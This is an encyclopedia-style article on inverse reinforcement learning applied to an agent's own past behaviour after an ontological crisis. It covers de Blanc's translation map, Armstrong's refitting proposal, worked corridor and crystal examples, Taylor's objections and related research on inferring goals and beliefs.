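# Inverse reinforcement learning on an agent's own past behaviour after a change of ontology

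## Ontological crises and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning on an agent's own past behaviour is a proposed way for an artificial agent to keep its goal when it replaces its model of the world. A better model may contain none of the things the goal mentions, in which case the agent has to work out what it should want. In November 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look back at what it did under the old model and search for a goal, stated in terms of the new model, that would explain those choices. His suggestion combines earlier research on this problem, known as an ontological crisis, with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour.

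### When a goal loses its meaning

An agent's ontology is its model of the world, which specifies the possible states, how actions change them, and what the agent observes in each. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes this meaning from the philosophical one, the study of the nature of reality. The agent's goal is often a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how much the agent wants it. Programmers who write this function by hand have to understand the states it refers to, so the goal depends on the ontology they had in mind.

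Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that starts with a classical model of physics. Its programmers want it to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature in classical physics depends on how atoms move, so they define the utility function in terms of moving atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries. The new ontology may not include atoms at all. The agent can still predict the effects of its actions, probably better than before, but its utility function needs an input that the new model does not supply. The agent cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves this problem, which is called an ontological crisis.

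In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond, scoring outcomes by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The system later develops a nuclear model of physics, with protons, neutrons and electrons but no primitive atoms. The programmers want it to conclude that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom. If it instead finds no carbon in the new model, it becomes indifferent between all the outcomes the model describes. It may still act, but what it does then depends on the tiny probability it still gives to a world where fundamental carbon atoms exist.

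One could avoid an ontological crisis simply by defining the agent's goal over its possible sensory inputs alone, since these stay the same whatever model it holds. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical universal agent, has a goal of this kind: it tries to maximise the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

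### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

His own answer is to translate. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a function φ that takes each state of O₁ to O₀, and he evaluates a new state by the utility of whatever it translates to. The new utility function is U∘φ: first apply φ, then U. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of new state j is therefore an average,

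U′(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i),

where φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j counts as old state i.

The result now depends on how the agent chooses φ. De Blanc considers only finite state models. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters a hidden state that depends (with some randomness) on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. A model with n states consists of one n×n matrix of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x, plus one matrix A that holds the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models have different states, but they can be compared because they share the same actions and observations.

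He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are identical up to relabelling, φ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly identical, φ should nearly be one. He defends this last requirement by arguing that both ontologies model the same reality and so should resemble each other. That is easy to accept for a small correction to a map of a building, but much less obvious for the step from classical to quantum physics, the case that motivates the paper.

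To turn these wishes into a criterion, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, that runs from O₀ to O₁ and need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicting there what action x will do, and translating the prediction back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. The same should hold with the roles exchanged. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also be similar, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

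De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another, P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two agree, and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. He applies it column by column, sums the results, and picks the pair φ, φ⁻¹ that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

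(The formula in his paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows his prose.) U does not appear in this sum. The translation depends on how the two models behave and would be the same whatever the agent wanted or had done so far.

Not all early readers were persuaded. In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, since it is not symmetrical. The asymmetry matters because de Blanc always treats a model's own predictions as the true distribution and the translated ones as the approximation, so a translation is penalized heavily for excluding what the model predicts and less for allowing what it does not. He gives no argument that an agent's values should follow that scale of penalties. Another commenter thought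 that the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that a search for specific algorithms was doomed or at least premature.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the criterion on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, but stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should now go to the new right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one cell short, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

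He searched for the two maps by hill climbing, a method that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the error. The search found several local optima. The best of ten runs produced this φ, with the resulting utilities in the last column:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | U∘φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
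| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new right end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the intuitive answer. This is largely because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Only one cell in each corridor looks like a right end, so any φ that gets the observations exactly right must send new cell 5, and no other cell, to old cell 4, which is enough to determine U∘φ for this goal. Observations don't identify a cell in the middle of the corridor in this way. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, the same φ would give utility 0.496 to new cell 3 and 1 to new cell 4, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

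The transitions cannot match perfectly because the new ontology has five cells and the old one has four. In the new ontology, a step right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. Predicting the same step through the old ontology, using de Blanc's matrices, gives probabilities of 0.14 for cell 3, 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.50 for cell 5. De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true for the end cells, but his figures give the middle cell of the five a 28% chance of mapping back to itself.

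He calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. It does not yet handle an agent whose sensors or motors change, two models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also never runs it on the temperature case.

### Reading a goal off behaviour

Soares mentions another approach, which is to keep the labelled examples used to teach the system its goal and reinterpret them once the system has a better model. He thought this was promising but that formalising it would require new ideas. An agent's past actions are also evidence about its goal, and IRL methods are designed to use that kind of evidence.

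Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first formal treatment in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large, so behaviour alone rarely singles out one reward function. They derived three algorithms for choosing one. Two of these need the whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories.

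Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a reward function R that scores each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a plain MDP the agent sees which state it is in, unlike the agent in de Blanc's models. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible, given the rewards, whereas IRL infers the rewards from a policy or a sample of actions.

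To get from one to the other an observer needs the quantity Q(s,a). This is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′),

with the sum over all next states s′. A flawless agent always takes the action with the highest Q. Real agents slip, so an IRL method needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how goals and beliefs produce actions, mistakes included. Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q:

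P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

or P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)) for short. The number β expresses how much confidence the observer has in the agent's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rule as a form of noisy optimality and count it among the three standard behaviour models in the field.

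The four-cell corridor shows how the rule makes mistakes rarer when they lose more reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step that it begins in cell 4, and γ is 0.9. In cell 3, stepping right has a Q of 9 and stepping left a Q of 7.29. With β = 1 the agent steps right 85% of the time, and with β = 5 it almost always does. In cell 1 the gap between the two actions is smaller, 0.73, because a wrong step there hits the wall and wastes one move, while a wrong step in cell 3 wastes two. At β = 1 the agent steps right from cell 1 67% of the time.

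The same rule can be used to infer the reward from behaviour. Suppose an observer does not know the reward but has a record of the agent stepping right from cells 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The rule (again with β = 1) gives these three choices a joint probability of 0.47 if the reward is at the right end and 0.008 if it is at the left end, so the record favours the right end by about sixty to one. Ramachandran and Amir multiply probabilities like these by a prior, a distribution over reward functions that the observer holds before seeing any behaviour, to get a distribution over the candidate rewards.

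Economists arrived at the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best option, and its choices look noisy because the observer cannot see part of what it cares about. The formula is consistent with both mistakes and hidden reasons, so whoever applies it has to decide which interpretation to adopt.

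The methods work at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommended routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. An engineer who only wanted to reproduce what travellers do could copy their policy directly. Ramachandran and Amir infer the reward because an agent can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. In an ontological crisis, the agent's model of the environment changes but the environment doesn't. The agent therefore has two versions of Russell's third ingredient, a model of the environment, because the model it acted on differs from the one it now believes.

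## The proposal to refit a utility function to past behaviour

In "Inverse reinforcement learning on self, pre-ontology-change", a post of four short paragraphs dated 18 November 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent use its new model to interpret its old choices. Armstrong is a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). The post is now on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, but the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018. The post most likely appeared first on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) launched in March 2015 for technical discussion of its research problems (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). According to Habryka's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the Alignment Forum's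 developers imported everything from that earlier forum.

### Shiny crystals in a quantum world

Diamonds were already a standard example in this field. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it is physically clear what counts as diamond. *Ontology identification* considers such an agent when all its hypotheses about the world are simulations of classical atoms, as physicists around 1900 might have written them, but the real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical.

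Armstrong's agent starts with a more primitive ontology than Soares's system. It believes something like ancient Greek science and gathers as many of the shiny crystals as it can. Then it learns quantum physics, which undermines its notion of what a diamond is. Soares's programmers could hope that their system would recognise a nucleus with six protons as the carbon atom it already knew. The Greek agent may have had no concept of carbon, but it has a history of picking up certain stones and leaving others.

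Armstrong suggests that the agent replay this history and ask what utility function, in a quantum world, could explain it. The agent makes this inference after changing its ontology, but the behaviour it tries to explain comes from before the change. The inferred utility function is defined in quantum terms from the start, so the agent never translates its old one.

### The method step by step

Armstrong gives no formulas. With the standard tools of IRL, and with O₀ and O₁ again as the old and new ontologies, the method could run like this:

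1. The agent collects its record from the time when it believed O₀: the actions a₁, a₂, … that it took and the observations it received.
2. It uses O₁ to work out which new states s₁, s₂, … it was in when it took those actions.
3. For each candidate utility function U₁ on the states of O₁, it calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if U₁ were its goal: P(record|U₁) = Πₜ exp(βQ₁(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(βQ₁(sₜ,a)). Here Q₁ is the quantity Q from before, computed with U₁ as the reward and O₁ as the model.
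4. It adopts the candidate with the highest score, or multiplies each score by a prior and keeps a distribution over candidates.

The old utility function and O₀ affect the result of this procedure only through the actions they led to. De Blanc's criterion uses both directly and does not depend on what the agent did.

Most of the detail in these steps is a reconstruction. Armstrong writes about replaying previous behaviour, which most naturally means going through a log. An artificial agent could also keep its old program and run it again in situations the log does not contain. Armstrong does not say which utility functions should be candidates. A quantum model allows an enormous number, including the amount of carbon in a diamond lattice and the amount of light sparkling off objects of any kind.

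He also does not choose a behaviour model. The one in step 3 treats the old agent as if it had planned with O₁, which it did not have. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a forum post on learning human values, describes this as the usual assumption in IRL, because the standard methods do not distinguish the observed agent's ontology from the observer's.

The last step is also open. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to keep a distribution over rewards, because the single most probable reward can be unrepresentative. They prove that an agent minimizes its expected loss by planning for the average reward under that distribution. But the average depends on the prior, and they suggest different priors for different problems, such as one that concentrates rewards near zero when most states probably matter very little. An agent that has lost its definition of diamond would have to decide what such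 a prior looks like over quantum states.

### The corridor, refitted

Suppose the agent in De Blanc's corridor starts at the left end and always presses right. According to its old model, it should see the right end after three presses. It doesn't, so it assumes one press failed to register and presses again. This time it sees the right end, and it keeps pressing right even though it has reached the wall.

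Later the agent learns about the fifth cell and can re-describe the record in the new ontology. Every press worked, and the third took the agent to cell 4 and the fourth to cell 5. This re-description is step 2, and it is easy here because the agent knows where it started and each move has only one possible result.

For step 3, take four candidates. The agent might get a reward of 1 for each step that leaves it in cell 5, for each press of the right button, for each step that leaves it in cell 4, or it might get no reward for anything. As before, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. (In the earlier four-cell example the reward depended on where a step began. Here it depends on where the step ends, so that rewards for cells and rewards for presses come at the same moment.)

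In the middle cell, if the goal is the right end, the agent presses right with probability 0.85, as it did in cell 3 of the shorter corridor. If the goal is pressing right itself, pressing right has a Q of 10 and pressing left has a Q of 9, because a wrong press loses one reward. The probability of pressing right is then 0.73. With no goal, it is 0.5. The table also gives the probability of pressing right at the wall, the joint probability of the four presses that took the agent there, and the joint probability when ten more presses against the wall are included. The last column gives the probability the agent ends up assigning to each candidate if it starts by treating all four as equally likely.

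| Reward for | Right in middle cell | Right at the wall | First 4 presses | All 14 presses | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in cell 5 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.018 | 59% |
| Pressing right | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.012 | 41% |
| Being in cell 4 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.000008 | 0.03% |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00006 | 0.2% |

The first four presses are only weak evidence against de Blanc's other answer, stopping one cell short, because an agent that wanted to be in cell 4 would also walk right most of the way. At the wall, however, that agent would want to turn back. After ten presses at the wall, the record favours cell 5 over cell 4 by about 2,300 to one, and even the assumption that the agent wanted nothing fits the record better than the assumption that it wanted to be in cell 4.

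The record helps much less in deciding between cell 5 and the right button. Only the walk to the wall distinguishes the two goals, and it favours cell 5 by 1.4 to one. At the wall both goals make another press equally likely, so further presses there don't change the odds. Ten walks from the left end would together favour cell 5 by about 36 to one. In this corridor the choice makes no practical difference, because both goals lead the agent to press right everywhere.

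These figures also depend on every reward being 1. The recorded agent never makes a mistake, so a larger reward always fits its behaviour better, because it makes mistakes less likely. A reward of 1.5 for pressing right would beat a reward of 1 for being in cell 5. Ramachandran and Amir keep fitted rewards from growing without limit by using a prior or setting a maximum size for rewards, and refitting would need something similar.

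Refitting has more trouble with an agent that wanted to be in old cell 3, the goal for which de Blanc's map gave an unclear answer. Such an agent cannot stand still in the middle of the corridor, so it has to keep stepping out and back. Suppose it walks from the left end to cell 3 and then always steps out to the left, going back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Each round trip is equally probable whether the goal is cell 2 or cell 3. The first two steps favour cell 3, but again only by 1.4 to one. Before the change, the agent knew which cell it wanted. Refitting throws this knowledge away. To use it, the agent would have to match old cell 3 to a new cell, and de Blanc's map is one way to do that.

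### Why an agent might learn from its own record

In return for this loss, nobody has to build a map by hand. The Greek agent's programmers do not need to foresee quantum physics or define a diamond in its terms. They only need the agent to keep a record of its past behaviour and have a method for inferring goals from it.

The agent is also an unusually good subject for IRL. A system that learns from people may first have to find them in its environment, and it has to guess what they saw. An agent that studies itself can have a complete log of its own actions and observations. It may also know how random its choices were, which would give it β, and when it was exploring instead of pursuing its goal. Ramachandran and Amir have to assume that the agent they observe is not exploring and that its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption is doubtful even here, because an agent that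 learned enough to replace its model of physics was probably changing its policy along the way, though it could look up when the changes happened.

The best argument for refitting is that the record contains what the agent's actions really did. The Greek agent had a false theory of crystals, but it picked up actual stones, which quantum physics can describe better than the old theory could. The agent can therefore use facts about those stones to connect its old goal to the new ontology, whereas De Blanc had to rely on a resemblance between the two models. This advantage depends on the quality of the record. An agent that stored raw images and weights could later work out that most of its stones were carbon, but it could infer little from the new physics if it had stored only the words "shiny crystal".

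Refitting also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve a planning problem in the new ontology to score each of a great many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir save time by moving between similar reward functions, whose best policies are usually almost the same, and they tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. A quantum description of a single crystal has vastly more states. Unless the agent can work with a much coarser description, refitting is no more practical for the diamond example than de Blanc's method is for his temperature example.

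Armstrong suggested tentatively that refitting might usefully extend the agent's original motivation to its new situation, and would at least guarantee "similar behaviour in similar circumstances". The main difficulty he saw was that an agent that understands quantum physics knows far more ways to affect the world than the agent whose behaviour it is trying to explain. The Greek agent could dig for crystals or trade for them, but it could not make them from graphite under high pressure. Armstrong also mentioned partial knowledge and noise, and thought all these difficulties were usual for IRL.

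This is fair for noise, because β accounts for it. Partial knowledge is harder to handle, because an agent with a false theory may make the same mistake every time the theory applies, whereas the formula in step 3 treats each mistake as an independent random error. One of the two comments on the post discusses this problem. It does not arise for the agent that always pressed right, because pressing right was the best choice under both models.

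## Whether refitting avoids translation between ontologies

Refitting seems to need no map between ontologies, because every candidate goal is defined in the new ontology from the start. The first commenter on Armstrong's post disagrees, saying that the proposal looks like "moving the complexity of the ontology mapping problem into the behavior model". To explain the correlated errors of an agent with a false theory, the behaviour model will probably have to describe the agent's original ontology and how it relates to goals in the new one, which was also the purpose of de Blanc's map.

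### The quartz in the hoard

Suppose the Greek agent's hoard turns out to contain quartz as well as diamond. Either the agent valued both, or it valued only diamond and could not tell it from quartz.

Say that picking up a stone costs 1 in effort and that a wanted stone is worth 2, so picking up a wanted stone gains 1 and picking up an unwanted one loses 1. With β = 1, the agent picks up a wanted stone with probability 0.73 and an unwanted one with probability 0.27. The record shows ten diamonds and ten pieces of quartz, all picked up. The diamonds are equally probable on every explanation, so only the quartz matters:

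| Goal | Behaviour model | Picking up one piece of quartz | Picking up all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and quartz | Agent knew the new ontology | 0.73 | 0.044 |
| Diamond only | Agent knew the new ontology | 0.27 | 0.000002 |
| Diamond only | Agent took every shiny crystal for diamond | 0.73 | 0.044 |

The refitting formula assumes that the agent planned with the new ontology, so it compares the first two rows and favours the goal of both crystals by 22,000 to one. It counts each piece of quartz as a separate slip, and ten slips in a row are very unlikely. But if one false belief caused all ten pickups, the agent made only one error, and the first and third rows fit equally well. A thousand more stones would not distinguish them, so the agent would end up believing whichever its prior favoured.

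The third row also contains a translation, because it relies on the assumption that the old agent's "crystal" means diamond in the new ontology. An agent that wanted only quartz and believed every crystal was quartz would fit the record just as well.

### Taylor's dilemma

On 20 December 2015, a month after Armstrong's post, Jessica Taylor gave a fuller version of the objection in *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*. She was writing about an AI that learns human values by watching people and then acts on those values. In her example, a person steers a vacuum cleaner along ten squares and can see only whether the current square is clean. The AI has a log of the person's actions and observations and must use it to work out what the person wants.

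Taylor considers two set-ups. In one, the person's values are a utility function over the person's own ontology, and the AI has to infer this ontology together with the utility function. It could then imitate the person, or choose plans that look good in the person's ontology, but neither would use the AI's better predictions. To use those, it has to translate the utility function into its own ontology, and Taylor points to de Blanc's paper for a way to do this.

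In the other set-up, the AI assumes that the person's values are already a utility function over the AI's ontology. Refitting is a case of this, with the agent's old self as the person. Taylor objects that this set-up gets the causes of behaviour wrong, because people act on preferences about the world as they understand it. Suppose a person makes a wrong calculation because they know no quantum physics. The AI must either conclude that the person wanted the wrong answer or treat it as an error. The AI will learn the wrong values unless its behaviour model is good enough to explain such errors, and a model that good contains all the complexity of the first set-up.

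She therefore preferred the first set-up, but had little hope for it. The map would have to handle abstract concepts such as a person's autonomy, which seemed to her much harder than recognising diamonds. It would also have to be right about nearly every possible future, because the AI searches for the future with the highest score. If the map presents even one bad future as good, the AI may choose a plan that leads to it. She concluded that none of the models in her sketch would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence.

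One commenter on the sketch argued, conversely, that a method that could infer goals from flawed behaviour in general would also deal with ontologies, so there was little point in working on them separately. Taylor mostly agreed. This would help refitting if such a method were close, but the commenter suspected that the general problem was ill-posed.

An agent that studies itself avoids some of Taylor's difficulties, because it doesn't have to guess its old ontology and needs no theory of human psychology. But searching over all possible futures is still dangerous. If the Greek agent's refitted goal gave some easily made kind of glass the same score as diamond, the agent would make glass.

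### An extension of the old preferences

The second comment on Armstrong's post, a reply to the first, expresses hope that refitting would extend the old preferences and not just translate them.

Refitting allows extensions, but past behaviour gives no reason to choose one over another. In the quartz case, the old ontology had one word for both crystals, so a direct translation values both. Refitting also allows a goal of diamond alone, which relies on a distinction the old agent could not draw. Any preference between diamond and quartz would come from the agent's prior over new utility functions.

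### An agent that remembers its old goal

Neither the comments nor Taylor's sketch discusses an agent that still has its old model O₀, utility function U₀ and planner. The argument in the rest of this subsection is not theirs, but it affects how useful refitting can be.

Such an agent can explain its errors exactly. It runs the old planner on the old model and sees why it picked up each piece of quartz. But its behaviour can then add nothing to what it knows about its old goal. The actions depended on U₀, O₀, β and what the agent had observed. Once these are known, the probability of each action is the same for every candidate U₁:

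P(action | U₁, U₀, O₀, β, observations) = P(action | U₀, O₀, β, observations).

All the candidates therefore get the same score in step 3, and refitting can't distinguish between them. The simpler formula ranked them only by relying on the false assumption that the agent had planned with O₁.

The record still contains new information about how the world responded. The old agent sometimes saw results it didn't expect, and the new model can describe what was really there. The agent's actions matter here because they determined which parts of the world it saw.

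In the corridor, an agent can compare the old cell it believed it was in at each moment with the new cell it was really in. Walking right, it mistakes new cell 4 for old cell 3 because it thinks a press has failed. Walking left, it makes the same mistake one cell before the left end.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed old cell, walking right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
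| Believed old cell, walking left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the agent walked both ways equally often, new cell 3 corresponds to old cell 2 half the time and to old cell 3 half the time. Every other new cell has a single counterpart. This map matches de Blanc's φ to within half a percentage point, although he found φ by comparing the two models, without using a record. The match is less surprising because the corridor is symmetrical. The agent can now compose its old utility function with this map to get U₀∘φ, as de Blanc did. This still translates its goal between ontologies, using a map estimated from experience.

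This map depends on the agent's habits. An agent that had only ever walked right would match new cell 3 entirely to old cell 3. If it wanted to be in old cell 3, it would now value new cells 3 and 4 equally, whereas an agent with the same goal that had walked both ways would value new cell 3 half as much as new cell 4. Both agents made the same discovery, so it is hard to see why they should now want different things.

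Refitting is more useful to an agent that never had an explicit utility function, such as one that learned a policy by trial and error, because its behaviour may be the best evidence of what it was pursuing. But such an agent may also lack an explicit model of the world, and then it has to infer both its goal and its false beliefs from the same actions.

### Inferring goals and false beliefs together

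This kind of inference involves more unknowns than the policy has free numbers. In the five-cell corridor a policy has five free numbers, the probabilities of pressing right in each cell. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A|−1) + |S|²|A| unknowns behind a policy with |S| states and |A| actions, covering the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about what its actions do. For the corridor this comes to 56. Researchers often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the agent's beliefs are true, but an agent in an ontological crisis can't assume that. When researchers know the reward, they can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game and inferred what the players believed about where to serve.

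*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a case much like the quartz. A simulated person walks through a small grid of restaurants and takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe. They may have wanted to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases. If the person firmly believed the noodle shop was open, the walk is most plausible when they also liked noodles a lot. If they didn't believe it was open, the walk gives no information about whether they liked noodles.

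Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same walk. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the program, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above resisting temptation. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it is a weaker test than checking whether the program recovers a goal that the experimenters already know. Evans and colleagues also say that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

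*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes the stronger test, which used simulated users with false beliefs about their controls. On a 7-by-7 grid, a user might press "left" and move down. The researchers first watched the user attempt tasks with known targets, and fitted the beliefs that made the button presses look sensible. An IRL method given these beliefs then recovered accurate rewards on tasks with unknown targets. The same method failed when it assumed that the user understood the controls. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm usually can't learn the right beliefs either if the rewards are unknown.

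The idea was also tested on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players' mistakes made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. When software converted their commands from the slower game to the real one, their rate of successful landings rose significantly.

These results support the first comment, because IRL worked when it had a good account of the user's false beliefs and failed without one. They are also mildly encouraging for an agent that has a record of its old beliefs, since it can skip the first stage. But the simulated users were wrong only about what the buttons did. The users and the IRL method both represented the world as the same 49 squares, so a reward for reaching a square meant the same thing in both representations. In an ontological crisis, the agent's old and new ontologies don't share a set of states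 in this way.

More recent models of mistaken people can share this limit. In one case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person sees part of what an AI did and assigns probabilities to the possible sequences of states and actions. The person can be wrong about which sequence happened, but the list of possible sequences is the same one the model uses for the rewards.

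The behaviour model must also account for learning if the agent was still learning when it made its record. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated learners on a 5 by 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions. An observer who wrongly assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 attempts by the learner (averaged over 150 runs). An observer who allows for learning can sometimes infer more from a learner than from an expert. In one environment that Giles and Chan designed to show this, four reward functions led to the same expert behaviour, so the observer could not tell which one an expert had. Learners with different rewards responded differently to their experiences, so the observer could eventually identify the reward of a fairly consistent learner. The Greek agent's record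 might similarly have settled the quartz question if the agent had once seen a crystal scratched and had then stopped collecting soft ones.

The record can mislead if it leaves out something the agent saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's sound decision can look like a mistake when the data omit what the doctor knew. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. An agent studying its own past behaviour has the same problem if its log is incomplete. It also has the opposite problem, because the new ontology adds facts the old agent didn't know.

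*MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates their beliefs from behaviour and then uses those estimates to infer the rewards. The paper leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future research.

### When a concept is sure to survive

If refitting can't avoid translation, it matters when a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a hidden variable of its own, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The theorem says when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. It assumes two things:

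- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the hidden variable is known, so the variable accounts for everything they have in common.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable Λᴬ also satisfies a third condition, redundancy, which means that Λᴬ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

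If Alice can work out Λᴬ from either observable alone, then Λᴬ is information the observables share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Λᴬ. Conversely, if every hidden variable Bob could use determines Λᴬ, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, because Bob could use either one. This is what redundancy means.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is temperature, the quantity in de Blanc's original puzzle. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of a distant one. Mediation and redundancy only nearly hold here, but the theorem shows that Bob's variable then nearly determines Alice's.

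The agreement condition is harder to satisfy in an ontological crisis, since an agent usually changes its physics because the new theory predicts different things. But the theorem requires the models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts will carry over to any new theory that fully explains how the parts are related.

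The Greek agent could apply this to its stones. Let X₁ and X₂ be the sparkle of two chips from the same stone. Either chip alone shows whether the stone is a shiny crystal, and suppose nothing else links their sparkle. If quantum physics makes the same predictions about the sparkle as the old ontology, its description of the stone must determine whether the stone is a shiny crystal. The old concept then has a guaranteed translation, which covers both diamond and quartz.

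The result changes if the agent measures hardness, which would let it tell diamond from quartz. Diamond is harder than quartz, so two chips from the same stone still resemble each other in hardness after the agent has classed the stone as a shiny crystal. An old model with only one kind of crystal cannot predict this resemblance. The old and new models then disagree about the observations, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation of the old concept.

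## What past behaviour says about new options

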